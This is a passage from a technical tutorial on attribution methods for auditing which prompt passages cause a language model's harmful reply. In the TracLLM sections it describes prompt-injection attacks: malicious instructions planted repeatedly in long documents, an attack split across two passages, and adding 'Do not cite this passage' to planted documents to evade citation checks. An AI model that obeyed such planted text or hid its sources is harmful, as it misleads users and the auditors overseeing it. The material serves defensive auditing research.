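Integrated gradients, occlusion, LIME and Shapley values all agree on the example network because it simply adds the trigger's effect to the topic word's. Suppose instead that a prompt contains two phrases, either of which is enough to produce the harmful reply:

$$y = \min(a + b, 1) \quad \text{at } a = b = 1.$$

The output is 1 with both phrases present and 0 with both removed. Removing only $a$ leaves the output at $\min(0 + 1, 1) = 1$, so $a$ scores 0 under occlusion, as does $b$. Along the straight path used by integrated gradients, the output is $\min(2\alpha, 1)$. Its slope with respect to each phrase is 1 until $\alpha = \tfrac{1}{2}$ and 0 afterwards, so each phrase scores 0.5. For Shapley values, whichever phrase is added first raises the output by 1 and the other adds nothing, so each phrase again scores 0.5 when averaged over the two orders.

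| Method | Model runs for $n$ features | Example network ($a$, $b$) | Redundant causes ($a$, $b$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1, plus a backward pass | 0, 0.5 | 0, 0 |
| Gradient times input | 1, plus a backward pass | 0, 0.5 | 0, 0 |
| SmoothGrad, noise of 0.5 | 1 per noisy copy, each with a backward pass | 0.2, 0.49 | 0.08, 0.08 |
| Integrated gradients | usually 20–300, each with a backward pass | 1, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
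| Occlusion | $n + 1$ | 1, 0.5 | 0, 0 |
| LIME | 1 per mask | 1, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Shapley values | $2^n$, or about $n$ per sampled order | 1, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |

When either of two phrases is enough to trigger a harmful reply, deleting one phrase at a time doesn't change the reply, so both phrases score zero. An auditor may then wrongly conclude that both are harmless, when the scores show only that neither phrase was necessary while the other was present.

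Redundant causes are common in attacks, because an attacker can repeat an instruction. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *TracLLM*, tested this directly. They took long documents, averaging 10,000 to 18,000 words, and inserted the same malicious instruction at five random places. The instruction told the model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to give a particular wrong answer. They cut each document into 100-word passages and had each method pick the five passages most responsible for the wrong answer. Precision is the share of those picks that really contained the instruction, and the ranges cover three datasets:

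| Method | Precision | Seconds per output |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.05–0.08 | 7–11 |
| Occlusion of one passage at a time | 0.17–0.21 | 182–464 |
| Shapley values, 5 random orders | 0.68–0.79 | 418–1,043 |
| LIME (a version called ContextCite) | 0.72–0.90 | 362–648 |
| Each passage on its own | 0.94–0.98 | 4–5 |
| TracLLM | 0.94–0.98 | 359–645 |

Occlusion took minutes per output and was wrong roughly four times in five. The gradient did even worse. Wang and colleagues attribute this to noise in long prompts, though saturation would have the same effect. Shapley values did about as well as the best methods when the number of orders rose from 5 to 20, but then took over an hour per output on one dataset.

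The simplest method in the table gives the model one passage at a time and measures how likely the original reply becomes. It took about five seconds and matched the best precision, because each copy of the instruction was enough by itself. It misses causes that only work together, which is the opposite of occlusion's weakness. Wang and colleagues showed this by splitting an attack across two passages, one stating Bob's favourite phrase and the other telling the model to output it. On GPT-4o-mini, scoring passages singly found 14% of the malicious passages, while TracLLM found 95%.

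An auditor with a short list of suspect passages can run three quick tests: delete each one, delete all of them together, and try each one alone. Asking the model which passages it relied on is even quicker, but an attacker can interfere with the answer. When Wang and colleagues added "Do not cite this passage" to planted false documents, GPT-4o's precision at citing them fell from 0.88 to 0.50 on one dataset.

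### From pixels to tokens

A pixel is a number or three, but a token's embedding has hundreds or thousands. The gradient is just as long, and the auditor must reduce it to one score. Liu and colleagues use the gradient's length. *ABLE* (2026), which compares language models by their attribution scores, uses gradient times input, here the dot product of the token's embedding $e_t$ with its gradient:

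$$s_t = e_t \cdot \nabla_{e_t} f.$$

The gradient's length and its dot product with the token's embedding can give different scores. A token with the embedding $(2, -1)$ and the gradient $(0.3, 0.5)$ has a gradient of length 0.58 but a dot product of only $0.6 - 0.5 = 0.1$. The length also has no sign, so it can't show whether a word encouraged or discouraged the harmful reply.

Liu and colleagues compared their method, Jacobian Scopes, with integrated gradients and gradient times input on six models of 1 to 4 billion parameters and two datasets. They removed the top-scoring tokens and measured how much less likely the correct word became. The best version of their method, which needs only a single backward pass, was clearly ahead in 10 of 12 settings, though often by a small margin (in one setting, −1.32 against −1.28, where lower is better). Integrated gradients did badly on one Gemma model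 but scored best on translation with a larger one. *GrAInS* (2025), which uses attribution to choose tokens for steering a model, found integrated gradients the most reliable of the gradient methods it tested. An auditor therefore can't assume that a ranking of methods on one model will hold for another.

### Inputs the model has never seen

A method has to change the input a lot to escape saturation, and the result may be unlike anything the model was trained on. The output can then reflect the unfamiliar input more than the removal of a cause. Deleting tokens leaves broken sentences and shifts every later token to a new position. Shilpika and colleagues note that many implementations therefore substitute a baseline token, which at least keeps the length stable. Shapley values and LIME use the model's outputs on prompts with large parts missing. Liu and colleagues' own test replaces tokens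 with zeros, so it gives higher scores to methods that predict the model's behaviour on inputs no user could type.

Integrated gradients has a version of this problem even when its answer looks right. In the example network, all of the trigger's credit comes from points where $a$ is below one third, but no real prompt has a fractional value of $a$. Completeness fixes the sum of the scores, but odd behaviour along the path can still change each feature's share.

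Murphy and Shrestha (2026) demonstrated this in *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, using functions of two variables. They moved a small bump around the baseline while keeping it far from the input they were explaining. The integrated gradients scores changed substantially whenever the bump crossed the straight line between the baseline and the input. Their remedy, Reveal-IG, starts with a broad cloud of random inputs and gradually narrows it to the real input, crediting features for changes in the model's average output. This reduces the effect of a bump far from the input but doesn't eliminate it. They report that, on two image classifiers, Reveal-IG came first or second on every measure, with its largest gains on tests that use the sign of the scores. It needed 500 sampled inputs per image (50 steps with 10 samples each), and they tested it on images and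 tabular data, not on text.

Another solution is to train the model on inputs with missing tokens. The diffusion language model in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* learns by filling in masked tokens, so integrated gradients can start from a mask token that appears often in training. Blends of that token and a real word are still unlike the training inputs, but both ends of the path are familiar. This option isn't available for most chatbots because they have no mask token.

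### Words that travel together

Tokens in real text are strongly correlated, and attribution methods differ in how they handle this. Sarpong and Commey distinguish two ways of computing the output when only some features are known. The marginal version fills in the missing features from other inputs, whether or not those inputs agree with the known features. The conditional version averages only over inputs that do agree. The two are guaranteed to give the same Shapley values only when features are independent.

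Suppose half of all prompts contain both the trigger and the topic word, and the other half contain neither. The average of $y$ is then 0.75. In the conditional version, learning that one is present implies that the other is too, so whichever is added first raises the average to 1.5 and the second adds nothing. Averaged over the two orders, each scores 0.375. In the marginal version, the trigger raises the average from 0.75 to 1.25 if it is added first and from 1 to 1.5 if it is added second, so it scores 0.5. The topic word scores 0.25.

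The marginal version is usually better for finding a cause, because the conditional one can credit a word that the model ignores if that word tends to appear next to one that matters. However, the marginal version runs the model on prompts with a trigger but no topic word, which never occur in this population.

Deleting a whole sentence can leave more natural text than deleting half a word, so scoring longer pieces of text avoids some of the problems with deletion. But the size of the pieces affects which parts of the input appear important. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* found that covering parts of a photograph with grey squares identified the main subject only when the squares were large.

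### Searching a long prompt

Wang and colleagues designed TracLLM to reduce the computation needed for long prompts. To find the five passages responsible for an output among 200, it first divides the prompt into eight groups of 25 and scores each group. It keeps the five highest-scoring groups, splits each in half, scores the halves, and repeats until only single passages remain, after about six rounds. The number of model runs grows with the logarithm of the number of passages, whereas ordinary sampled Shapley values need runs in proportion to the number of passages.

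Two adjustments make the search more accurate. TracLLM averages only the largest 20% of the increases that a group produces across different orders, and it takes the highest score from three methods: Shapley values, occlusion and testing each group alone. When causes are redundant, this stops the copies from lowering one another's scores. In the two-phrase example, keeping only the larger of each phrase's two increases would give scores of 1 and 1. These sum to 2, but the output is only 1, so TracLLM's scores can rank possible causes but can't measure what share of the harm each one caused.

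The most useful result for an audit comes from deleting the passages that TracLLM identifies as responsible for an output. When each document contained three malicious instructions, Wang and colleagues cut the attack's success rate from 77–96% to at most 3% by deleting the five passages that TracLLM picked. They also prove that the method finds every responsible passage if any one of them is enough to produce the output, or if all of them are necessary, as long as the auditor asks for at least as many passages as there are causes. Real prompts can mix the two cases, so this guarantee may not apply to them.

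TracLLM always returns the number of passages requested, whether or not they are malicious. With one planted instruction and five passages requested, it found 93% of the malicious passages, but its precision was only 0.24. With an 8-billion-parameter model, it also takes six to eleven minutes per output on these documents, so it suits investigating a single incident better than routine monitoring.

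Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, address something that single scores can't express at all. When $a$ and $b$ are each either 0 or 1, the redundant example is exactly

$$y = a + b - ab.$$

The last term is an interaction, an effect that the two phrases have together and neither has alone. LIME's linear formula has no term for it. The best linear fit to the four masked outputs accounts for two thirds of their variation ($R^2 = 0.67$), and adding up the Shapley values accounts for only one third.

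ProxySPEX masks random subsets of the input, runs the model on each, and trains a set of small decision trees to predict the results. It then extracts the important interactions from the trees. This works because interactions in language models tend to be nested, so when three words matter together, pairs of them usually matter too. On average across four datasets, ProxySPEX predicted the model's output on new masks about 15% to 25% better than a sparse linear fit. It also needed about a tenth as many model runs as SPEX, the earlier method it builds on.

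Even a tenth is still a lot of runs, about 5,300 for a prompt of 100 sentences at the largest setting that Butler and colleagues tested. The random masks also remove about half the text each time, so a good fit mostly describes the model's behaviour on badly damaged prompts. An auditor cares more about what happens close to the full prompt. Butler and colleagues checked this by removing a few features from the complete input, and the features ProxySPEX chose changed the output more than those the linear fit chose.

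## Trace the output back through the weights

Weight-based methods follow the network's connections backwards from the output, which avoids the many model runs that removing features requires. The usual ones need one or two forward passes and a single backward pass. Two older methods use only the model's weights and don't run it.

### Scores from the weights alone

The older methods are easiest to state for a network with one hidden layer, meaning one layer of neurons between the inputs and the output. Let $w_{ij}$ be the weight from input $i$ to hidden neuron $j$, and $v_j$ the weight from that neuron to the output.

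Garson's algorithm, from 1991, divides each neuron among its inputs in proportion to the absolute values of their weights. It multiplies each share by the absolute value of the neuron's output weight, adds up the results for each input, and rescales them to sum to 1:

$$s_i = \frac{g_i}{\sum_l g_l}, \qquad g_i = \sum_j \frac{|w_{ij}|}{\sum_k |w_{kj}|}\,|v_j|.$$

In the example network, the first two neurons take input only from the trigger and the third only from the topic word. All three output weights have an absolute value of 1, so $g_a = 1 + 1 = 2$ and $g_b = 1$. The trigger scores two thirds and the topic word one third. Garson's algorithm ranks the trigger first, but it does so by wrongly adding the contributions of the first two neurons, which work against each other. The topic word would also still score one third if its weight were 50 instead of 0.5.

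Published versions of the formula differ. *Prediction of phenolic compounds and glucose content from dilute inorganic acid pretreatment* uses the version above, while *Prediction of Bonding Strength of Externally Bonded SRP Composites* leaves out the output weights. *Construction of a Robust Cofactor Self-Sufficient Bienzyme Biocatalytic System for Dye Decolorization* treats the shorter version as Garson's original and the longer one as a later modification. The two versions give the same result on the example network only because its output weights are all the same size.

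The connection weight method keeps the signs:

$$s_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\, v_j.$$

The trigger now scores $3 \times 1 + 3 \times (-1) = 0$ and the topic word scores $0.5 \times 1 = 0.5$.

In *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance*, Olden, Joy and Death (2004) tested such methods on data they simulated from relationships they had chosen, so they knew the true importance of each variable. An earlier comparison of eight methods had used real ecological data, for which the true importance was unknown. The average similarity between a method's ranking of the variables and the true ranking was 0.92 for connection weights and between 0.28 and 0.74 for the other methods. Garson's algorithm did worst, although ecologists used it more than any other method.

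That is a good reason to keep the signs, but the test used small networks and concerned the overall ranking of variables. It doesn't show whether either method can explain a single output, or how they perform on a deep network. The data was also simulated, so the results may not hold when real relationships are less tidy than the chosen ones. And the true ranking described the data, so a sound method could look wrong if the network had learned the data badly.

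The weights alone can't explain a single output of a deep network, because they are the same for every input. *Migrating from partial least squares discriminant analysis to artificial neural networks* notes that a model's linear coefficients directly give each feature's contribution when the activation functions are linear. But a ReLU network is linear only while the same neurons stay on. At $a = b = 1$, all three neurons in the example network are on, and the connection weights equal the gradient. At $a = 0.2$ and $b = 1$, the second neuron is off, and the trigger supplies 0.6 of the output of 1.1 even though its connection weight is still zero.

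Transformers, the networks behind most chatbots, make the problem worse. Every token passes through the same weights wherever it stands in the prompt, so no weight belongs to, say, the third word. How much information one token takes from another also depends on the prompt. Scores from weights alone also don't allow a simple comparison of a model before and after fine-tuning. The guide to NeuralNetTools on CRAN, the R package archive, warns against comparing connection weight scores between models.

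### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, combined the weights with the activations from one run. LRP starts with the output value, calls it relevance, and divides it among the neurons that produced it. Each neuron then divides its own relevance among its inputs. If neuron $j$ receives the total $z_j = \sum_i x_i w_{ij} + c_j$, where $c_j$ is its bias, the basic rule is

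$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon\, \mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\, R_j.$$

The small number $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. Ignoring it, the calculation for the example network at $a = b = 1$ goes as follows:

1. The output of 1.5 is the sum of 3, −2 and 0.5, so the three neurons receive relevance of 3, −2 and 0.5.
2. The first neuron's only input is the trigger, which receives 3.
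3. The second neuron's total of 2 consists of 3 from the trigger and −1 from its bias. Its relevance of −2 therefore divides into −3 for the trigger and +1 for the bias.
4. The third neuron passes its 0.5 to the topic word.

The trigger gets a score of $3 - 3 = 0$, the topic word 0.5 and the bias 1. Together they add up to the harm score of 1.5, but an auditor who looks only at the input scores will find two thirds of it missing. The bias doesn't help explain what caused the reply, because it has the same value on harmless prompts.

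Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, mention two alternatives: dividing the bias's relevance equally among the inputs, or leaving the bias out. If the auditor leaves it out, the second neuron returns all of its −2 to the trigger. The trigger then scores 1 and the topic word 0.5, which looks much better. But the following network gives the same output for every $a$ of zero or more:

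$$y = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - 3a) + \mathrm{ReLU}(0.5b).$$

At $a = b = 1$ its first neuron is off, so when the bias of 1 is left out, the topic word is the only contributor and gets the entire 1.5. The two networks therefore have identical outputs but very different explanations, which violates implementation invariance. The basic rule, which assigns the bias its share, gives 0 and 0.5 for both networks.

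Another variant treats positive and negative contributions separately. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) describes a family of such rules, called αβ-LRP. The simplest follows only the positive contributions, which are 3 and 0.5 in the example network. The output of 1.5 is therefore split 6 to 1, giving the trigger a score of about 1.29 and the topic word about 0.21. This avoids the cancellation that hid the trigger, but it would also hide a safety instruction that made the harmful reply less likely.

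### Comparing two runs with DeepLIFT

Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, introduced DeepLIFT, which runs the network on both the real input and a baseline. It then explains the difference between the two outputs. For each neuron, it divides the change in activation by the change in the total going in:

$$m_j = \frac{f(z_j) - f(z_j^0)}{z_j - z_j^0}.$$

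Here $f$ is the neuron's nonlinear function and $z_j^0$ is its total in the baseline run. With one hidden layer, the score of an input is

$$s_i = (x_i - x_i^0) \sum_j w_{ij}\, m_j\, v_j.$$

In the example network with a zero baseline, the second neuron's total goes from −1 to 2 while its activation goes from 0 to 2, so $m_2 = \tfrac{2}{3}$. The other two ratios are 1. The trigger scores $3 \times 1 \times 1 + 3 \times \tfrac{2}{3} \times (-1) = 1$, and the topic word scores 0.5. These scores are complete and match those from integrated gradients. The bias gets no attribution because it is the same in both runs.

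Shrikumar and her co-authors show why this matters with a single ReLU neuron whose bias is −10. When its input is 10.01, its output is 0.01. Gradient times input and basic LRP both give the input a score of 10.01 and the bias a score of −10, while DeepLIFT gives the input a score of 0.01.

The method also handles two phrases that are each enough to cause the harmful reply, giving 0.5 to each. It has trouble with $\min(x_1, x_2)$, where the rule above gives all the credit to the smaller input, as integrated gradients does. For such cases, Shrikumar and her co-authors designed another rule, RevealCancel, which treats positive and negative changes separately.

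| Method | What it reads | Trigger $a$ | Topic word $b$ | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garson | weights | 0.67 | 0.33 | ignored |
| Connection weights | weights | 0 | 0.5 | ignored |
| Basic LRP | weights and one run | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| LRP without the bias | weights and one run | 1 | 0.5 | ignored |
| LRP, positive contributions only | weights and one run | 1.29 | 0.21 | 0 |
| DeepLIFT, zero baseline | weights and two runs | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

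### Modified gradients

Basic LRP gives the same scores as gradient times input in the example network, and this is not a coincidence. To compute a gradient, the backward pass multiplies the weights along each path from the input to the output. It also multiplies by the slope of every nonlinear function on the way, then adds up the paths. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* proves that basic LRP and DeepLIFT do the same calculation with a different number in place of the slope:

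| Method | Number used at each neuron | Final step |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | $f'(z)$ | multiply by the input |
| Basic LRP | $f(z)/z$ | multiply by the input |
| DeepLIFT | $\big(f(z) - f(z^0)\big)/(z - z^0)$ | multiply by the change from the baseline |

For a ReLU, $f(z)/z$ equals the slope, which is 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off. Basic LRP is therefore the same as gradient times input on any network whose only nonlinear functions are ReLUs, and it misses saturated features for the same reason. Agreement between the two methods on such a network gives an auditor no additional evidence.

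Many language models use smoother functions, for which the two methods can differ. With GELU, a common replacement for ReLU, the slope at $z = -1$ is about −0.08 but $f(z)/z$ is about 0.16, so the two methods give that path opposite signs. With a sigmoid function, the ratio can become very large near zero. At $z = 0.01$ it is about 50, while the slope is 0.25. In tests on handwritten digits, LRP failed to produce meaningful scores for networks with functions like the sigmoid, whose output isn't zero when the input is zero.

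DeepLIFT is close to integrated gradients, but it uses an average slope for each neuron separately instead of averaging the gradient of the whole network along a path. The two agreed closely in most of the tests in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*. They diverged on a network that multiplied activations together, where DeepLIFT's scores no longer added up to the difference in output.

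*Playing the Network Backward* points out that the proof of overlap between the families leaves out the αβ rules. The paper brings these rules and ordinary gradients into one framework by describing the backward pass as a game between two players who choose which connections to follow.

### Attention, normalisation and biases in transformers

The basic LRP rule doesn't specify how to divide credit between two activations that are multiplied together, which happens in every attention layer of a transformer. The layer computes three lists of numbers for each token, called a query, a key and a value. The match between one token's query and another's key is an attention logit. A softmax function turns these logits into attention weights that sum to 1, and the layer's output is the sum of the values multiplied by those weights. Despite their name, attention weights are activations, because the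 model computes them afresh for each prompt.

CP-LRP, which Ali and colleagues proposed in 2022, treats the attention weights as constants and assigns all the relevance to the values. AttnLRP assigns half to the values and half to the attention weights. Achtibat and colleagues justify the equal split with the Shapley value for a product, with a baseline of zero.

Suppose a token gives attention of 0.8 to the trigger, whose value is 2, and 0.2 to the topic word, whose value is 0.5. The output is $1.6 + 0.1 = 1.7$. CP-LRP gives 1.6 to the trigger's value and 0.1 to the topic word's. AttnLRP gives them 0.8 and 0.05, and passes the same amounts to the two attention weights. It then passes relevance from the attention weights $A_i$ back to the logits $u_i$:

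$$R_{u_i} = u_i \Big( R_{A_i} - A_i \sum_k R_{A_k} \Big).$$

If the logits are 1.39 and 0, the trigger's logit gets $1.39 \times (0.8 - 0.8 \times 0.85) \approx 0.17$ and the topic word's logit gets zero. The other 0.68 is absorbed by a hidden bias term. Achtibat and colleagues argue that this loss is justified because softmax produces equal, nonzero weights even when every logit is zero, so part of its output doesn't come from the input.

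Subtracting 1.39 from both logits leaves the attention weights unchanged, but the formula now assigns the 0.17 to the topic word's logit. This happens because the rule, like gradient times input, implicitly measures from zero, and zero has no special meaning for an attention logit.

CP-LRP avoids this problem, but it takes where the model attended as given and doesn't explain why the model attended there. A phrase that affected the output only by directing attention to another part of the prompt would therefore get no credit. Holding the generated "Sure" fixed caused the same difficulty for an auditor, because it hid the trigger's influence on the next word.

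Normalisation layers divide a token's activations by a measure of their size or spread, to keep the numbers in a manageable range. If LRP replaces this step with a linear approximation around the actual activations, the bias term absorbs almost all the relevance. CP-LRP and AttnLRP instead treat the divisor as a constant, so relevance passes through the division unchanged. Both methods therefore ignore any influence an activation has through the divisor.

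In AttnLRP, ordinary biases absorb relevance as they do in the basic rule, and functions such as GELU pass on all the relevance they receive. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early implementations of LRP for transformers used LRP rules inside the attention blocks but not in the feed-forward blocks between them. A report that an auditor "used LRP" is therefore incomplete unless it gives the rule for each type of layer.

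Newer software reduces the work of applying these rules. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) applies them to the operations that machine-learning libraries already record for computing gradients, so users don't need to write new code for each architecture. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026), which studies forecasting transformers, computes LRP as the input multiplied by a modified gradient, which takes only one backward pass.

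### Tests on language models

Achtibat and his co-authors tested AttnLRP by replacing tokens with a baseline value, first from most to least relevant and then in reverse. A good ranking should make the model's confidence fall quickly in the first case and slowly in the second. For next-word prediction on Wikipedia text with LLaMA 2-7B, the area between the two confidence curves was 10.93 for AttnLRP and 7.85 for CP-LRP. Integrated gradients scored 4.05, and gradient times input scored 0.18, not far above a random ranking.

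Achtibat and his co-authors also checked how often the top-scoring token was part of the correct answer in a reading-comprehension test. On Mixtral 8x7B, a mixture-of-experts model, it was 96% of the time with AttnLRP and 50% with CP-LRP. On Flan-T5-XL, which has no expert layers, it was 94% and 91%. They attribute the difference to Mixtral's expert layers, which contain further softmax functions and multiplications. They admit that the test's assumption, that the model relied on the marked answer, isn't entirely accurate.

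A year later, *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng et al., 2025) challenged AttnLRP on two grounds. The first is that the equal split depends on the order of multiplication. For $y = x_1 x_2 x_3$ at $(2, 3, 4)$, where $y = 24$, the scores are 6, 6 and 12 if the network computes $(x_1 x_2) x_3$, but 12, 6 and 6 if it computes $x_1 (x_2 x_3)$.

You et al. found the same effect in two small attention networks that classified handwritten digits. The networks had identical weights and outputs, but their AttnLRP scores had a correlation of only 0.79. Neither network had a softmax. In a standard transformer, the softmax sits between the two multiplications and prevents this particular reordering, so the experiment doesn't show how much the problem affects a chatbot.

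The second objection concerns softmax itself. You and colleagues compared LRP scores with leave-one-out scores, another name for occlusion, on BERT-base models that judge whether short sentences (SST) and longer film reviews (IMDB) are positive. The removal gap below is the difference between removing tokens from least to most relevant and from most to least relevant, where higher is better:

| Method | SST: correlation with occlusion | SST: removal gap | IMDB: correlation with occlusion | IMDB: removal gap |
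|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |

On short sentences, CP-LRP agreed with occlusion much better than AttnLRP did. You et al. switched off the softmax rule in selected layers and found that most of the improvement came from the middle and later ones. They conclude that the softmax rule is a major source of error.

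That conclusion depends on treating occlusion as the ground truth, which their own results give reason to doubt. On the film reviews, both versions of LRP had about twice the removal gap of occlusion. Occlusion misses redundant words, and a long review can express the same opinion many times. AttnLRP also had a slightly larger removal gap than CP-LRP on the short sentences, despite agreeing less with occlusion. It is safer to conclude that CP-LRP better predicts the effect of deleting one token from a short text, and that neither version is clearly better at finding a group of tokens that matter together.

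CP-LRP's approach of holding attention fixed has some support in image models. *Playing the Network Backward* reports that, in one image-classification transformer, a measure of how well the scores located the object fell from 0.711 with attention held fixed to 0.624 with ordinary gradients sent through the attention block. But AttnLRP did better on LLaMA 2 and Mixtral, which generate text.

An auditor with access to the weights can run each version with about one backward pass, however long the prompt is. The auditor can then delete the top-scoring tokens from each list as a group and re-score the original reply. If a phrase scores high under AttnLRP but low under CP-LRP, it may have influenced the reply by redirecting the model's attention.

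## Compare methods that disagree

An auditor who runs several methods on one harmful reply will often get several answers. This happens even in the example network. The table shows seven methods' scores at $a = b = 1$, with zero as the baseline wherever a method uses one:

| Method | Family | Evaluates the network away from the prompt? | Trigger $a$ | Topic word $b$ | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
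| Gradient | sensitivity-based | no | 0 | 0.5 | topic word |
| Connection weights | weight-based | no | 0 | 0.5 | topic word |
| Basic LRP | weight-based | no | 0 | 0.5 | topic word |
| Integrated gradients | sensitivity-based | yes | 1 | 0.5 | trigger |
| Occlusion | sensitivity-based | yes | 1 | 0.5 | trigger |
| DeepLIFT | weight-based | yes | 1 | 0.5 | trigger |
| Garson | weight-based | no | 0.67 | 0.33 | trigger |

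Each side includes methods from both families, so a method's family doesn't help predict its result. It matters more whether the method evaluates the network anywhere other than at the prompt. Integrated gradients, occlusion and DeepLIFT compare the output with the network's output when the trigger is absent, so their scores include the rise in $y$ at low $a$. The gradient and basic LRP use only the saturated state at $a = b = 1$, and the connection weights cancel without the network being run.

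A baseline only helps if it lies on the far side of that rise, which the average input does not.

Garson's algorithm makes no such comparison and ranks the trigger first only because it ignores signs. Removing the second neuron's bias exposes the mistake:

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(3a) - \mathrm{ReLU}(3a) + \mathrm{ReLU}(0.5b).$$

The trigger now has no effect at any strength. Integrated gradients, occlusion and DeepLIFT all give it zero importance, but Garson's algorithm still gives it two thirds of the total.

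### How often methods disagree

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) was the first systematic study of disagreement between explanation methods, though Neely and colleagues had compared several methods by rank correlation in 2021. Krishna, Han and colleagues first asked 25 data scientists what counts as a disagreement. Of these, 21 had often encountered one, and 24 said that raw scores from different methods aren't comparable. They cared more about which features rank highest, their order and their signs.

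Krishna and colleagues turned the answers into six measures. The right-hand column below applies them to integrated gradients and basic LRP in the example network, with $k = 2$:

| Measure | Definition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | share of the top $k$ features that both lists contain | 1 |
| Rank agreement | share that both lists contain in the same position | 0 |
| Sign agreement | share that both lists contain with the same sign | 0.5 |
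| Signed rank agreement | share with the same position and sign | 0 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman correlation over a chosen set of features | −1 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | share of feature pairs that both put in the same order | 0 |

Feature agreement is perfect here only because there are two features to choose from. A milder version of this problem affects COMPAS, one of Krishna and colleagues' datasets, which describes criminal defendants by seven features. They compared the top five features, and any two sets of five out of seven share at least three, so feature agreement could not fall below 0.6.

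The six methods tested disagreed a lot on the stricter measures. For a neural network trained on COMPAS, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for multiple defendants. The gradient and SmoothGrad agreed strongly with each other, as did gradient times input and integrated gradients, but the two pairs disagreed strongly. This split roughly matches the division between methods that measure sensitivity and methods that measure contribution.

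Most pairs of methods had a rank agreement below 0.1 over the top 11 words on a classifier of news articles. On images, LIME and KernelSHAP (a way of estimating Shapley values) had a rank correlation of 0.90 when scoring segments, while integrated gradients and SmoothGrad had a rank correlation of 0.001 when scoring pixels. Krishna and colleagues suggest that agreement depends on the size of the pieces being scored, although the two comparisons also involve different methods.

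They then asked a second group how they resolve disagreements at work. Of the 14 who had encountered disagreements, seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve them, and two used a measure such as fidelity. The paper's headline figure, that 86% use arbitrary heuristics or don't know what to do, is therefore based on 12 people. When the researchers showed participants conflicting explanations, about a third of the reasons they gave for choosing one were that it matched their intuition better. An auditor who chooses this way will tend to pick the method that confirms what they already suspect.

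### Different questions and wrong answers

Koenen and Wright reproduced the disagreement on COMPAS but argue that it comes mainly from methods measuring effects against different baselines. In their simulated formula, the terms $X_1$ and $X_2$ each add their own value to the output, and they average 0 and 2 respectively. When $X_1 = 1$ and $X_2 = 2$, measuring from zero gives $X_1$ a score of 1 and $X_2$ a score of 2. Measuring from the average gives $X_1$ a score of 1 and $X_2$ a score of 0, which reverses the ranking. Both calculations are correct, and the two scores for $X_2$ differ by exactly 2 in every case.

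To get round this, Koenen and Wright correlated each feature's scores with its known effects across 1,000 test cases. Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and approximations of Shapley values tracked the known effects closely. Plain gradients did not, but when the effects were linear or the features were categorical, they almost perfectly separated the features that mattered from those that didn't.

Methods can disagree even when they use the same baseline. In the example network, gradient times input and integrated gradients both measure from zero, but the first gives the trigger 0 and the second gives it 1. Gradient times input also did much worse in Koenen and Wright's simulations when the effects were non-linear. Their data had no interactions or correlated features, which *GRANITE* (2026) treats as the two main sources of disagreement. The GRANITE method divides the data into regions where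 interactions or correlations have little influence, so that different methods give similar explanations within each region.

### What one score per feature cannot express

*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* gives a precise condition for agreement. A method satisfies Sensitivity-$n$ if, for every set $S$ of $n$ features, the scores add up to the drop in output when someone removes the whole set:

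$$\sum_{i \in S} s_i = f(x) - f(x \text{ with every feature in } S \text{ set to zero}).$$

Occlusion satisfies Sensitivity-1 by definition. With a zero baseline, completeness is Sensitivity-$n$ with $n$ equal to the total number of features. The paper's proposition is that gradient times input, integrated gradients, basic LRP, DeepLIFT and occlusion satisfy Sensitivity-$n$ for every $n$ only when the model behaves linearly, and that they then all give the same scores.

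If the model is linear, each method gives feature $i$ the score $w_i x_i$, and removing a set of features lowers the output by the sum of their scores. No pair of scores has this property for the two redundant phrases, where $y = \min(a + b, 1)$ and $a = b = 1$. Removing either phrase alone doesn't change the output, so both scores would have to be 0, but removing both lowers the output by 1, so the scores would also have to sum to 1.

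The paper's proof assumes, not quite correctly, that every non-linear model contains two features like these. The example network is non-linear in the trigger, but the effects of the trigger and the topic word add up, so integrated gradients, occlusion and DeepLIFT correctly predict the effect of every removal. The proposition still holds for the five methods taken together, because gradient times input and basic LRP wrongly predict that removing the trigger changes nothing.

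When features interact, no set of scores, one per feature, can predict the result of every removal, so an auditor can't fix the problem by choosing a better method. When one feature's effect merely levels off, a better method can help, because some methods correctly predict the result of removing that feature and others don't.

The same paper removed random sets of features and measured how well the sum of their scores tracked the change in output. On a shallow network that judged film reviews, all the methods agreed and did almost perfectly, because each word contributed roughly independently of the others. Elsewhere, occlusion was best at identifying the few most important features, but it became less accurate as the sets grew. The paper recommends integrated gradients, DeepLIFT or LRP for capturing the joint effects of many features.

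### Preferences for words and positions

A method can also favour certain words or positions in the text regardless of what the model does. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, trained two text classifiers, BERT and the newer ModernBERT, on sequences of 20 tokens with random labels. Some sequences contained only full stops and commas. There was nothing to learn, so an unbiased method should pick each position as the most important equally often.

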